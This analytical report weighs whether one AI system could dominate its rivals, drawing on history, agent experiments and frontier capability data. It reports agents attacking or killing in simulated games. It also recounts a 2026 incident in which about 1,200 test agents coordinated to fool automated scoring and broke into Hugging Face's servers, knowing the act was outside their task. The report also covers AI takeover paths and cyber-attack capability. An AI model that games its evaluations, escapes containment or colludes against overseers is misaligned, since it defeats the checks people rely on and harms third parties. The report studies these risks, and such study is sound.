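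The Cold War is the only clear two-power period in the modern record, and it coincided with nuclear weapons, so the effects of having only two powers are hard to separate from the effects of the weapons. It ended without a war between the main rivals when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. One of two advanced AI systems could also disappear because of its own internal problems, leaving the other dominant without an attack.

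Waltz wrote in 1979 that in a system of three powers, two can easily gang up on the third, divide what it had, and leave a system of two. If he was right, A, B and C would be in more danger than two AI systems or a somewhat larger group would be.

### Small forces that overthrew empires

In the examples so far, large states sought domination. In the 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo argued that a very small force can also win. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of many thousands nearby. The Spaniards had better weapons, horses, and experience of earlier conquests, but they were not vastly more intelligent than their opponents. Kokotajlo concluded that an AI might need only a moderate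 advantage to take over. Wu also accepts that a breakthrough can be decisive if only one side has it, and cites European ships and guns as an example.

One common reply is that the Spanish won in large part because of disease. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then killed many of the city's people, including the new emperor. In the Inca empire, an epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father before Pizarro arrived, and Atahualpa and his brother had fought a civil war over the succession.

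Kokotajlo's third case is a partial answer to this. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, in a region where disease gave Europeans no such advantage. But these were ports, and the large states inland survived. An AI counterpart to smallpox would be malicious code that spread through B and C but left A unharmed, which is conceivable if B and C share software.

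The other reply is that Cortés had local allies. When he besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards but tens of thousands of indigenous soldiers, many from Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the Aztecs. This weakens the claim that a small force can win alone, but it supports the earlier worry that A could recruit B against C. Tlaxcala kept some privileges after the victory but became part of the Spanish empire.

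The examples are also famous because the attackers won. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four survivors of his expedition reached Mexico. An estimate of how often such attacks succeed would have to include failed expeditions like this one.

### What selected cases can show

A single case can disprove a claim that something always or never happens. Qin's conquests show that one power can eliminate six others despite a long tradition of alliances, and the nuclear monopoly shows that a four-year lead in an important weapon need not end in domination. Cases can also reveal ways to win or lose that a simple model leaves out, such as using a bribe to get a capable general removed.

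Historical cases are much less useful for estimating probabilities. Suppose a researcher chose eight systems of states at random and found that six ended in domination. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between 35% and 97%. Real samples are worse, because writers choose cases that interest them, and systems that influenced each other do not count as separate trials.

Even a reliable rate for states might not apply to AI systems. No state could copy itself, restore itself from a backup, or double its capability in four months. Backups would make B harder to eliminate than a Chinese kingdom, but fast copying could let A take advantage of a victory sooner than any conqueror did. The comparison is weakest on timing, because Qin needed 135 years from its first reforms to its final victory, and A might have three months.

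## Experiments with competing programs and AI agents

Researchers can repeat a computer experiment and change one condition at a time, which is impossible with historical cases such as Qin's wars. Some have let simple programs compete for a computer's memory. Others have put AI agents into games where they can share, threaten or kill. Each agent is a language model that reads a description of its situation and chooses an action.

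### Ray's digital ecology

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray describes Tierra, a virtual computer in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Each run began with a single program of 80 instructions in a memory with room for 60,000. This program could only copy itself, but random errors changed some of the copies. Once the memory was 80% full, the operating system began deleting programs, mainly the oldest and the most error-prone. Ray set no goal for the programs, so success meant leaving more copies than the others.

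The first program soon filled the memory with about 375 copies. Parasites typically appeared within a few million executed instructions. One was only 45 instructions long, because a single-bit error had made its parent miscalculate its own length and copy only part of itself. The parasite had no copying code, but it could run a neighbour's, and it outcompeted the longer programs it depended on. When these hosts became scarce, many parasites had no code to run and died, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey in the Lotka-Volterra model.

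Some hosts then became immune, and a 51-instruction parasite got around the immunity. Other hosts became "hyper-parasites", which captured the processor time of any parasite that tried to use them. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and took over the whole memory. Some of their descendants could copy themselves only next to similar programs, and a 27-instruction cheater then invaded by inserting itself between them.

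No type stayed dominant forever. In the longest runs, programs of 80-odd instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then much longer programs replaced them within another 1 or 2 million. Ray's larger computers executed about a million instructions a minute, so the shorter programs dominated for three hours to a day and were replaced within two minutes. If A dominated B and C for a long time, that alone would be weak evidence that it would always dominate them.

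Ray also switched off mutation to test pairs of programs, much as Gause had paired species. A 79-instruction program coexisted with an 80-instruction one, but eliminated a 93-instruction one after about 6 million executed instructions. It took less than 1 million to eliminate a program that needed about 40% more instructions than normal to copy itself.

A parasite could also protect diversity. Of 20 host sizes that started together, 8 remained after 30 million instructions. When Ray added one type of parasite, 16 sizes, including the parasite's, remained after a similar time. Perhaps the parasite most harmed whichever hosts were most common. In the three-system case, C might similarly help B survive by exploiting weaknesses in A, if A ran in most data centres and was therefore the most rewarding target.

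### Programs that try to crash each other

A program in Tierra could run another program's code but not overwrite it, so it could not attack directly. In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs can overwrite each other. These programs, called warriors, share a memory of typically 8,000 cells, and each is written to crash the others and be the last one running.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify warriors. Their main experiment had 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. In every round, they ran an evolutionary search for a new warrior that did well against the earlier ones. A warrior earned points for each moment it survived, and more points when fewer others were still running. It defeated an opponent if it scored higher in a duel.

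This design cannot show whether one warrior would stay dominant, because each round searches for a warrior that can beat the previous champions, which cannot adapt. It does show how far superiority over one opponent carries over to others. In a simpler, one-round experiment, the search produced a specialist against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the specialists defeated or tied with 96% of the human-written warriors, but the average specialist did so against only 28%. Similarly, an AI system that prepared only to defeat B might be badly prepared for C.

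Over more rounds, the warriors became better against opponents in general. One of them defeated or tied with about 85% of the human-written warriors and lost to the rest. Kumar and colleagues also found rock-paper-scissors circles among the warriors, like the one among the three strains of *E. coli*. Testing new warriors against up to ten earlier champions, instead of only the latest one, reduced the number of circles by 77%. Some circles therefore arose because the search ignored older opponents, and an AI system with a good record of past attacks might avoid them.

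Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in which opponents they could beat, although their code remained just as varied. The trend was weak and visible only across many runs. If it also held for AI systems, B and C could end up with the same weakness even if their developers shared no code.

### Agents that can share or kill

Unlike the programs in Tierra and Core War, language-model agents can weigh alternatives and send messages. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models on a grid where agents lost energy at every step and died when it ran out. Agents could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. In 1,000-step simulations with the population capped at 60, only agents running GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked others.

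In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other source of energy. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, or at most about 40 with the other's energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83% of trials.

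Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's original behaviour may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it became much rarer when the prompt described the situation as a game. But the model may just have continued the kind of story each prompt suggested. The original prompt also told the agents they could kill others to get energy.

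The samples were small too. Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but their percentages and standard deviations fit six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time.

### Simulated nuclear crises

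In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games.

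A model won by knocking out its opponent or by being in the better position at the end. At least 86% of games ended in a knockout. The results of the 18 games between different models depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline:

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

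GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game with a deadline, it mostly held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the last turn, when Gemini had predicted a conventional one. Payne had built random accidents into the simulation, and one of them turned the attack into all-out nuclear war.

This resembles Fearon's preventive attack, in which one side strikes because its prospects are about to get worse. If B knew that A would finish an unbeatable new model in June, that date could have the same effect as the deadlines in Payne's games. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios than those without, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

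No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. This may be only weak evidence that AI systems would be bad at making the deals Fearon describes. Payne's rules declared a winner in every game, so two leaders who settled their dispute could not both win. The models also lost nothing outside the game by starting a nuclear war.

### A stronger player against six weaker ones

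The board game Diplomacy is more relevant to the question of coalitions. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private, and then reveal their moves at the same time. They can make alliances, but nothing forces them to keep their promises.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a version of the game Diplomacy for language models. The tested model always played France, and six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small, played the other powers. Each tested model played 20 games with three rounds of negotiation per turn. Larger models scored higher on average, so greater ability helped even in a game where six opponents could unite against the leader.

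A higher score doesn't mean that a model eliminated everyone else, and it doesn't show whether the six opponents tried to combine. The models also made errors in 6–14% of their orders, so a coalition of small models might fail through incompetence. Such a failure would be weak evidence of what B and C would do if they were nearly as capable as A.

### Do copies of one model favour each other?

A thousand copies of A count as one system only if they act together. If copies of a model naturally cooperated with each other and not with other models, each model family might act as one system. In the best controlled test of this, agents decided whom to cooperate with based on the labels they saw rather than the actual model.

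In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into two games and ran each setup 50 times. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader. In the other, they voted to remove each other until the number of agents left equaled the starting size of the smallest family. With three families of three agents, the first removal required six votes, so two families could together expel a member of the third.

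When agents could see labels naming each other's model family, they split into factions along family lines. When the labels were hidden, no factions formed, although the underlying models were the same. When the labels were false, so that an agent running on one model might carry the name of another, agents formed factions according to the false labels. Del Giudice and colleagues found factions in all 24 experiments with visible family labels, true or false, and in none of the 12 without them. Visible labels also cut the groups' success rate from 96% to 81%.

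A system whose agents trusted labels this much would be easy to infiltrate. System A could give its own agents system B's label and have them join B's discussions.

However, the agents in these games gave up nothing by favouring their own label. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, found that the large effect of a bare group label collapsed once agents could keep points for themselves. Favouritism depended more on what agents had seen others do. On all 15 models tested, it almost disappeared after agents saw their group treat everyone equally, and it reversed after they saw their group favour the other side. The stronger models relied on an individual's own record when it conflicted with the group's.

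Chen also found that offers could not persuade members to leave an established group, though a simple invitation could draw away some weaker models. If this held for advanced systems, A would have a harder time bribing B to abandon C than Qin had bribing Chu to abandon Qi. But Chen's agents played for points, while Qin's rivals had much more to gain or lose.

Believing that an opponent is a copy can also make a model less cooperative. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a game in which two players each received 10 points in each of 20 rounds and could put any number of them into a common pot. The pot grew by 60%, and the players split it equally. Each point contributed therefore gave both players 0.8 points, so the contributor lost 0.2 points but the pair gained 0.6.

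Long and Teplica had GPT-4o play against Claude Sonnet 4, with 100 games for each combination of prompts. They told GPT-4o either that it was playing another AI agent or, falsely, that it was playing itself. When the prompts told both players to maximise their own payoff, GPT-4o contributed about 3.0 points more per round if it believed it was playing itself. When the prompts told both to put collective welfare first, that belief lowered its contribution by about 2.3 points per round.

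These effects shrank to 0.1 points more and 0.5 points less in a second study, which reworded the prompts and stopped reminding the models who they faced or asking for their reasoning. In a third study, four real copies of one model played together in 50 games per condition. Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it was told about the copies and instructed to help the group. GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

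Cooperation between real copies can also result from how the experiment is designed. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) warns that if every player is a copy of the same model, a fixed habit can look like a strategic choice. It also notes that a prompt can suggest an equal split by giving a group target and a number of rounds. If four agents must contribute a total of 40 points over ten rounds, for example, one point per agent per round is the obvious answer, even for a model that ignores what the others do.

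Even real cooperation between copies can have different causes. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) distinguish an agent that cares about its group from one that helps copies only because they share its goals. Researchers could tell the two apart by giving a copy the opposite goal, since only the first agent would keep helping it. If A's copies were like the second agent, A could split into rival systems as soon as some copies received different goals.

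Perrault and Wilder applied their methods to current models in a simulated workplace. Each agent earns credits by doing tasks and pays 10 credits per round to keep running. If its balance falls below zero, it shuts down for good. An agent with 9 credits therefore risks shutdown if it chooses tasks that pay only a colleague. Perrault and Wilder conclude that different models cooperate for different reasons, and that changing how the prompt describes the task or the agent's role can dramatically alter their behaviour. This sensitivity to prompts is also a reason for caution about reports of models shielding one another from shutdown.

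### What the experiments leave out

The agents in these experiments have no lasting goals of their own. They get a goal from the prompt or infer one, and it usually ends with the game. If A wanted control of the world's data centres, one extra sentence about a game would probably not make it give up. Agents with strong and stable goals could be more aggressive than GPT-4o, or more careful because they had more to lose.

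The rules also permit conflict and often suggest it. Core War consists of attacks, one of Del Giudice and colleagues' games requires agents to vote each other out, and Masumori and Ikegami's prompt presents killing as a source of energy. An attack rate of 83% in such a game therefore does not estimate how often real systems would attack. Real systems could also find kinds of attack or agreement that researchers had not listed as options.

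None of the agents can improve itself, so the experiments cannot test whether a small lead would grow. Programs in Tierra changed only through random errors and the mixing of code, and they competed for a fixed amount of memory. In Core War, an outside search produced each new warrior, and winning did not make the next search faster. The language models kept the same weights throughout. Researchers could study growing leads by letting agents use what they win to get more computing power for later rounds, though this would still differ from an AI designing a better AI.

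The finding that agents form factions according to visible labels would probably transfer best to real systems. Developers already use text to give deployed agents names, roles and information about each other, as in the experiments. The use of false labels also separated the effect of the text from that of the underlying model. The result held across different tasks and group sizes, and it doesn't depend on the agents caring about winning.

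For A, B and C, this means that sharing weights is not enough to make many copies act as one system, and that agents built on different models might act together if their instructions identified them as a group. Chen's results suggest that loyalty to the group would weaken once it put the agents at a disadvantage, unless they had also seen each other stay loyal. More capable systems might also check whether other agents' group labels were true, especially if trusting a false one could get them destroyed.

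## What deployed AI systems show about leads and about encounters between systems

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its competitors needed about a year to produce a better model. That lead was four times as long as A's in the three-system example, yet Google, Anthropic and others kept competing. Competition for customers is much milder than a conflict between autonomous systems, but it shows how quickly real developers catch up with a leader.

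### How long a model stays ahead

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for longer than any model since. OpenAI's o1, which reasons step by step before it answers, had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

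A developer's lead can outlast its model's, because companies sometimes overtake themselves. Four models from the spring of 2026 illustrate this:

| Model | Developer | Release | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March | 157.9 | 155.4–165.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 28 May | 158.3 | 154.6–165.9 |
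| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |

GPT-5.5 Pro replaced GPT-5.4 Pro at the top after seven weeks. But no other company matched GPT-5.4 Pro's score until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, 12 weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro came out. Anthropic then came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro in less than seven weeks.

The ranges overlap so much that the order is uncertain. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 0.3 points equal about a week of progress. The range for GPT-5.5 Pro covers about ten months of progress. Some of this uncertainty probably affects all models alike, which would make the order more reliable than the ranges suggest, but a few of the 17 changes may still be noise.

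The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites results that imply a doubling time of 4.2 months on software tasks since late 2024. At that pace, the leader would be about 1.3 times as capable as a rival seven weeks behind, and 1.6 times as capable as one 12 weeks behind. The 12-week figure is close to the 1.7 in the growth equation's example, which uses a four-month doubling time.

A system's lead can be longer than release dates suggest. If A's developer finishes a model in January and uses it privately until June, the public record omits five months of A's advantage. The error cancels out only if B's and C's developers hold back their models for equally long.

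### How far behind the followers are

Many developers trail the leaders on the index and never reach the top. Some of them release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download and run. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of three months behind the best closed ones. For the period since January 2026, it gives a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points.

At 14 points a year, however, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also suggests a longer lag. It scored 152.7 in June 2026, about seven months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro exceeded that score in November 2025. The lag in months depends a good deal on how one measures it, so "four to seven months" is a safer summary than either figure alone.

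Many of the leading open-weight models come from China, so the gap between the United States and China partly overlaps with the gap between closed and open-weight models. In a comparison starting in 2023, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

All these figures are based mainly on public tests, which may make the followers look better than they are, because a developer can prepare a model for well-known tests without making it equally good at other work.

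If B's weights are public, copies may sit on thousands of private computers, and neither B's developer nor A can recall them. According to Epoch AI, the best models that run on a graphics chip in a home computer are at most about a year behind the frontier. A could still make such rivals harmless by controlling the large data centres, since a model on a home computer cannot run a million copies of itself. But destroying every copy would require searching the world's computers.

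### Leads in the ability to attack

General scores are weak evidence of whether A could disable B, which would probably require skill in breaking into computer networks. AISI measures this skill on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range in April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and The Decoder reported that it performed about as well as Mythos Preview and was the second model to finish the range. Anthropic's lead on this test therefore lasted only weeks.

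A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Even if the two were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large more than a third of the time. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done that before, so it is better evidence that Anthropic was ahead again.

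Open-weight models trail closed ones by months on this skill too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched models from four months before on short tasks, and one from almost seven months before on the ranges. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. By October 2026 Z.ai had a newer model, GLM-5.3, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it 6–7 months behind the closed frontier. The two organisations use different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has grown again.

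AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the best closed models before attackers have similar models without safeguards. Anthropic's partners, for example, used Mythos Preview to find and repair weaknesses in software before its public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious weaknesses in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Such searches favour defenders in the long run if they find nearly all the weaknesses and repair them in time.

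Repairs can take too long to reach users, though. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 could work out attacks on the Firefox browser from repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A follower half a year behind can therefore still do damage, so B might be able to retaliate against A long before catching up.

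### Attack times and the newest test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range whose builders had not planted any route into the network and had added stronger protections. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on this range, so the results don't show how far ahead OpenAI was.

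Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a rough idea of attack speed, with a median of 42.6 hours per run for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. Even the slower model could repeat its attack more than 25 times within a seven-week lead. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, A wins whenever its lag is longer than its attack time, so these figures look alarming for B.

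But these figures are too low to serve as A's attack time. Nobody was watching the simulated network or responding to the intrusion, and AISI had switched off one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models only had to gain control of one research network. To eliminate B, A would have to do this against an AI developer's security staff and then find and delete the backups. The deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

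GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range and GPT-6 Astra always did, so a small lead in general ability could turn no chance against a particular target into near-certain success. The 1.3 or 1.6 calculated from doubling times may therefore understate the advantage that a few weeks' lead gives in a conflict.

### Why rivals catch up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power could compete. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or use the leaders' models to improve their own.

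Methods spread even when companies keep the details secret. Within months of OpenAI's release of o1, several other developers built reasoning models, some with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something works is a large part of the discovery, because rivals can then spend money on it with less risk. Researchers also carry knowledge between rivals, in both directions, when they talk to each other and change employers.

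A follower can learn from a leader's model by training on many of its answers, a practice often called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way. By comparison, about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to smaller models.

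How much ability carries over depends on the size of the model that learns. R1 scored 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions. A smaller model that learned from it scored 62.1%, but one with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for having several times less computing power, but not ten times less. If it made up for a factor of five, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to a twofold one.

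Copying explains the followers' lag better than it explains the short leads at the top. The median lead is seven weeks, but Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes about three months, so a rival that started one on the day it saw the leader's new model would need at least that long to respond. Most models that took the lead must therefore have been in development before the model they overtook came out, although some developers may have reacted in time by improving an existing model, which is faster. The leading companies mostly work in parallel on similar ideas, with enough chips to try them.

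A could stop distillation by keeping its model private, and it could slow the spread of its methods by guarding them. Neither measure would do much if B were already halfway through training an equally good model, and A would have to sabotage B to stop it.

### What could make a lead last longer

Computing power is the most obvious candidate. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. AI developers use most of their computing power for experiments, so a company with more chips can also discover better methods faster. American companies are now building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less certain about later years. This concentration keeps poorer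 developers from competing, but it doesn't separate the leaders from each other as long as several of them can afford such data centres.

A company could also keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers. Rivals would then have none of the model's answers to train on, and might not know what was possible. The company would lose revenue that it could have spent on chips, unless using the model for its own research earned more.

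Bostrom's argument depends on this third possibility. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that AI was helping AI research perhaps noticeably but not decisively, and expected this to change within a few years. Companies with more chips could then run more AI systems as researchers, so the gap in capability could grow even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

When AI does most of a company's research, the work people still do limits how much faster the research gets. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI takes over 80 days of that work and does it ten times faster. The project then takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. If AI takes over only half of the work, the project is about 1.8 times as fast.

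One test and one investigation from 2026 indicate how good AI was at research. On Zero Energy, AISI saw models form hypotheses, test them with experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on any of its earlier ranges. The independent investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had to understand more than a thousand very long records of what AI agents had done. They used about $400,000 worth of computing time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They could not have done the work in six days without it, but they also found errors and poor judgements in its analysis, some only after a long time. They believed that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. AI of this quality speeds up people's research a great deal, but they still have to check its work.

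Faster research would lengthen A's lead only if B and C did not get the same help. If A starts three months ahead and it alone becomes 1.8 times as fast, then after a year B, still working at the old speed, will need almost 13 more months to reach the level A has at that point.

A lead can also shrink because the leader stops. Suppose A's developer is seven weeks ahead and halts training for two weeks after a dangerous incident. If B's developer carries on, A's lead falls to five weeks. If A's developer only delays a release and continues its research, outsiders see a shorter lead although the real one is unchanged. If both developers halt training for the same two weeks, the lead stays at seven weeks, but B's engineers can use the time to repair its software. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, this helps B as much as a defence that takes two weeks less to build. A joint pause could therefore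 make it harder for A to win.

### Whether one company could win the market

A might never need to attack its rivals if customers and investors abandoned them. Economists say a market "tips" when one provider ends up with nearly all the customers because having more of them makes its product much more attractive or cheaper. Telephone networks tended to tip because people wanted to join the network their friends used. This effect is weaker for AI models, because a model works about as well for a person whose friends use a different one.

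Fixed costs are a stronger reason for tipping. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion on a new model. A company with 100 million paying customers spends $100 per customer, while one with 20 million spends $500. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra have argued that such economies of scale could concentrate the market for large models among a few companies.

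So far, followers have caught up quickly, which has worked against this. Epoch AI concludes that a company would find it hard to keep a market advantage with a model of fixed ability, because something similar soon becomes available cheaply. For example, a long attempt at one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. Less than seven months later, GLM-5.2 got equally far for about $46. A follower that learns from the leader's model also avoids spending part of the $10 billion.

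The evidence counts against one company winning merely because its model was briefly the best, but it counts less against a market with only three or four survivors. If each new model costs several times more than the last, companies may drop out because they can't raise the money, even if their researchers are as good as anyone's. In the three-system case, C could disappear this way without being attacked.

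### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, many AI agents acted together against a real organisation without any human telling them to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could break into software, and each was supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and one at Redwood Research, both of which study risks from AI.

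The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. Some agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat, found a place where they could leave each other messages, and began to cooperate. The first message appeared there on the evening of 8 July, and in the following days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

They were mostly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked and how to fool it. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, looking for clues. By the afternoon of 11 July, less than three days after the first message, about 700 agents had joined the attack. It faded on 12 July, by which time many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack had produced little of use to them.

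Lo and Zhao cite the incident to support their claim that controlling AI systems with imperfect checks can reward them for appearing to comply. Axios concluded in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to turn into a product. Someone who compared only public models would not have known that it existed, so public scores can miss some of what a developer has.

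### Whether the agents were one system

For a few days, the agents on the message board came close to being one system. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed work on, or used agreed words to claim a task or tell each other to stop. Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached the group's results alone.

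Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing the test, because the results would help the others. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon joined in. Their recorded reasoning shows that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would be useful and wanted to help their "peers".

Most of the tens of thousands of agents never took part, even though many ran on the same models as those that did. About 5% of the attackers ran on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and worked with the rest. Access to the board and a shared problem united the group, rather than a common model, much as a visible label was enough to form factions in the experiments of Del Giudice and colleagues. Both of the attackers' models came from OpenAI, so the incident does not show whether agents from rival developers would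 have joined forces as easily.

It was also a weak test of the agents' loyalty, because a way to fool the scoring would have helped nearly all of them, which left them little reason to compete. Agents recruiting for risky experiments looked for others that had little time left, or that believed they had already disqualified themselves and so had little to lose. One OpenAI researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain much of their behaviour. Even so, they did not always coordinate well, and some of their projects broke down into conflicts.

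Perrault and Wilder's test, which gives one copy the opposite goal, would show more. If 600 of the agents had been told that they would pass only if the other 600 failed, the agents might have split into two hostile groups. But A's developers cannot assume that its copies will stay separate just because they are supposed to, so the number of systems could change within days.

If A and B agreed to let AI inspectors watch for a breach, copies of A would be poor inspectors of A. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse records of agents that included copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They noticed no lies from it but could not rule out that it had misled them, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying.

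The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find information there, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they wanted to disable another AI system or stop someone from building one. For the conflict between A, B and C, the incident is therefore evidence about ability more than motive. It shows that agents can organise an attack on a real company within three days, even when each of them started with a narrow task and no plan to work with the others. To want to remove B, A's copies would need a reason to care about what B might do later, which the agents in OpenAI's test never had. But agents with no interest in B could also damage it if its servers held something they needed to pass a test.
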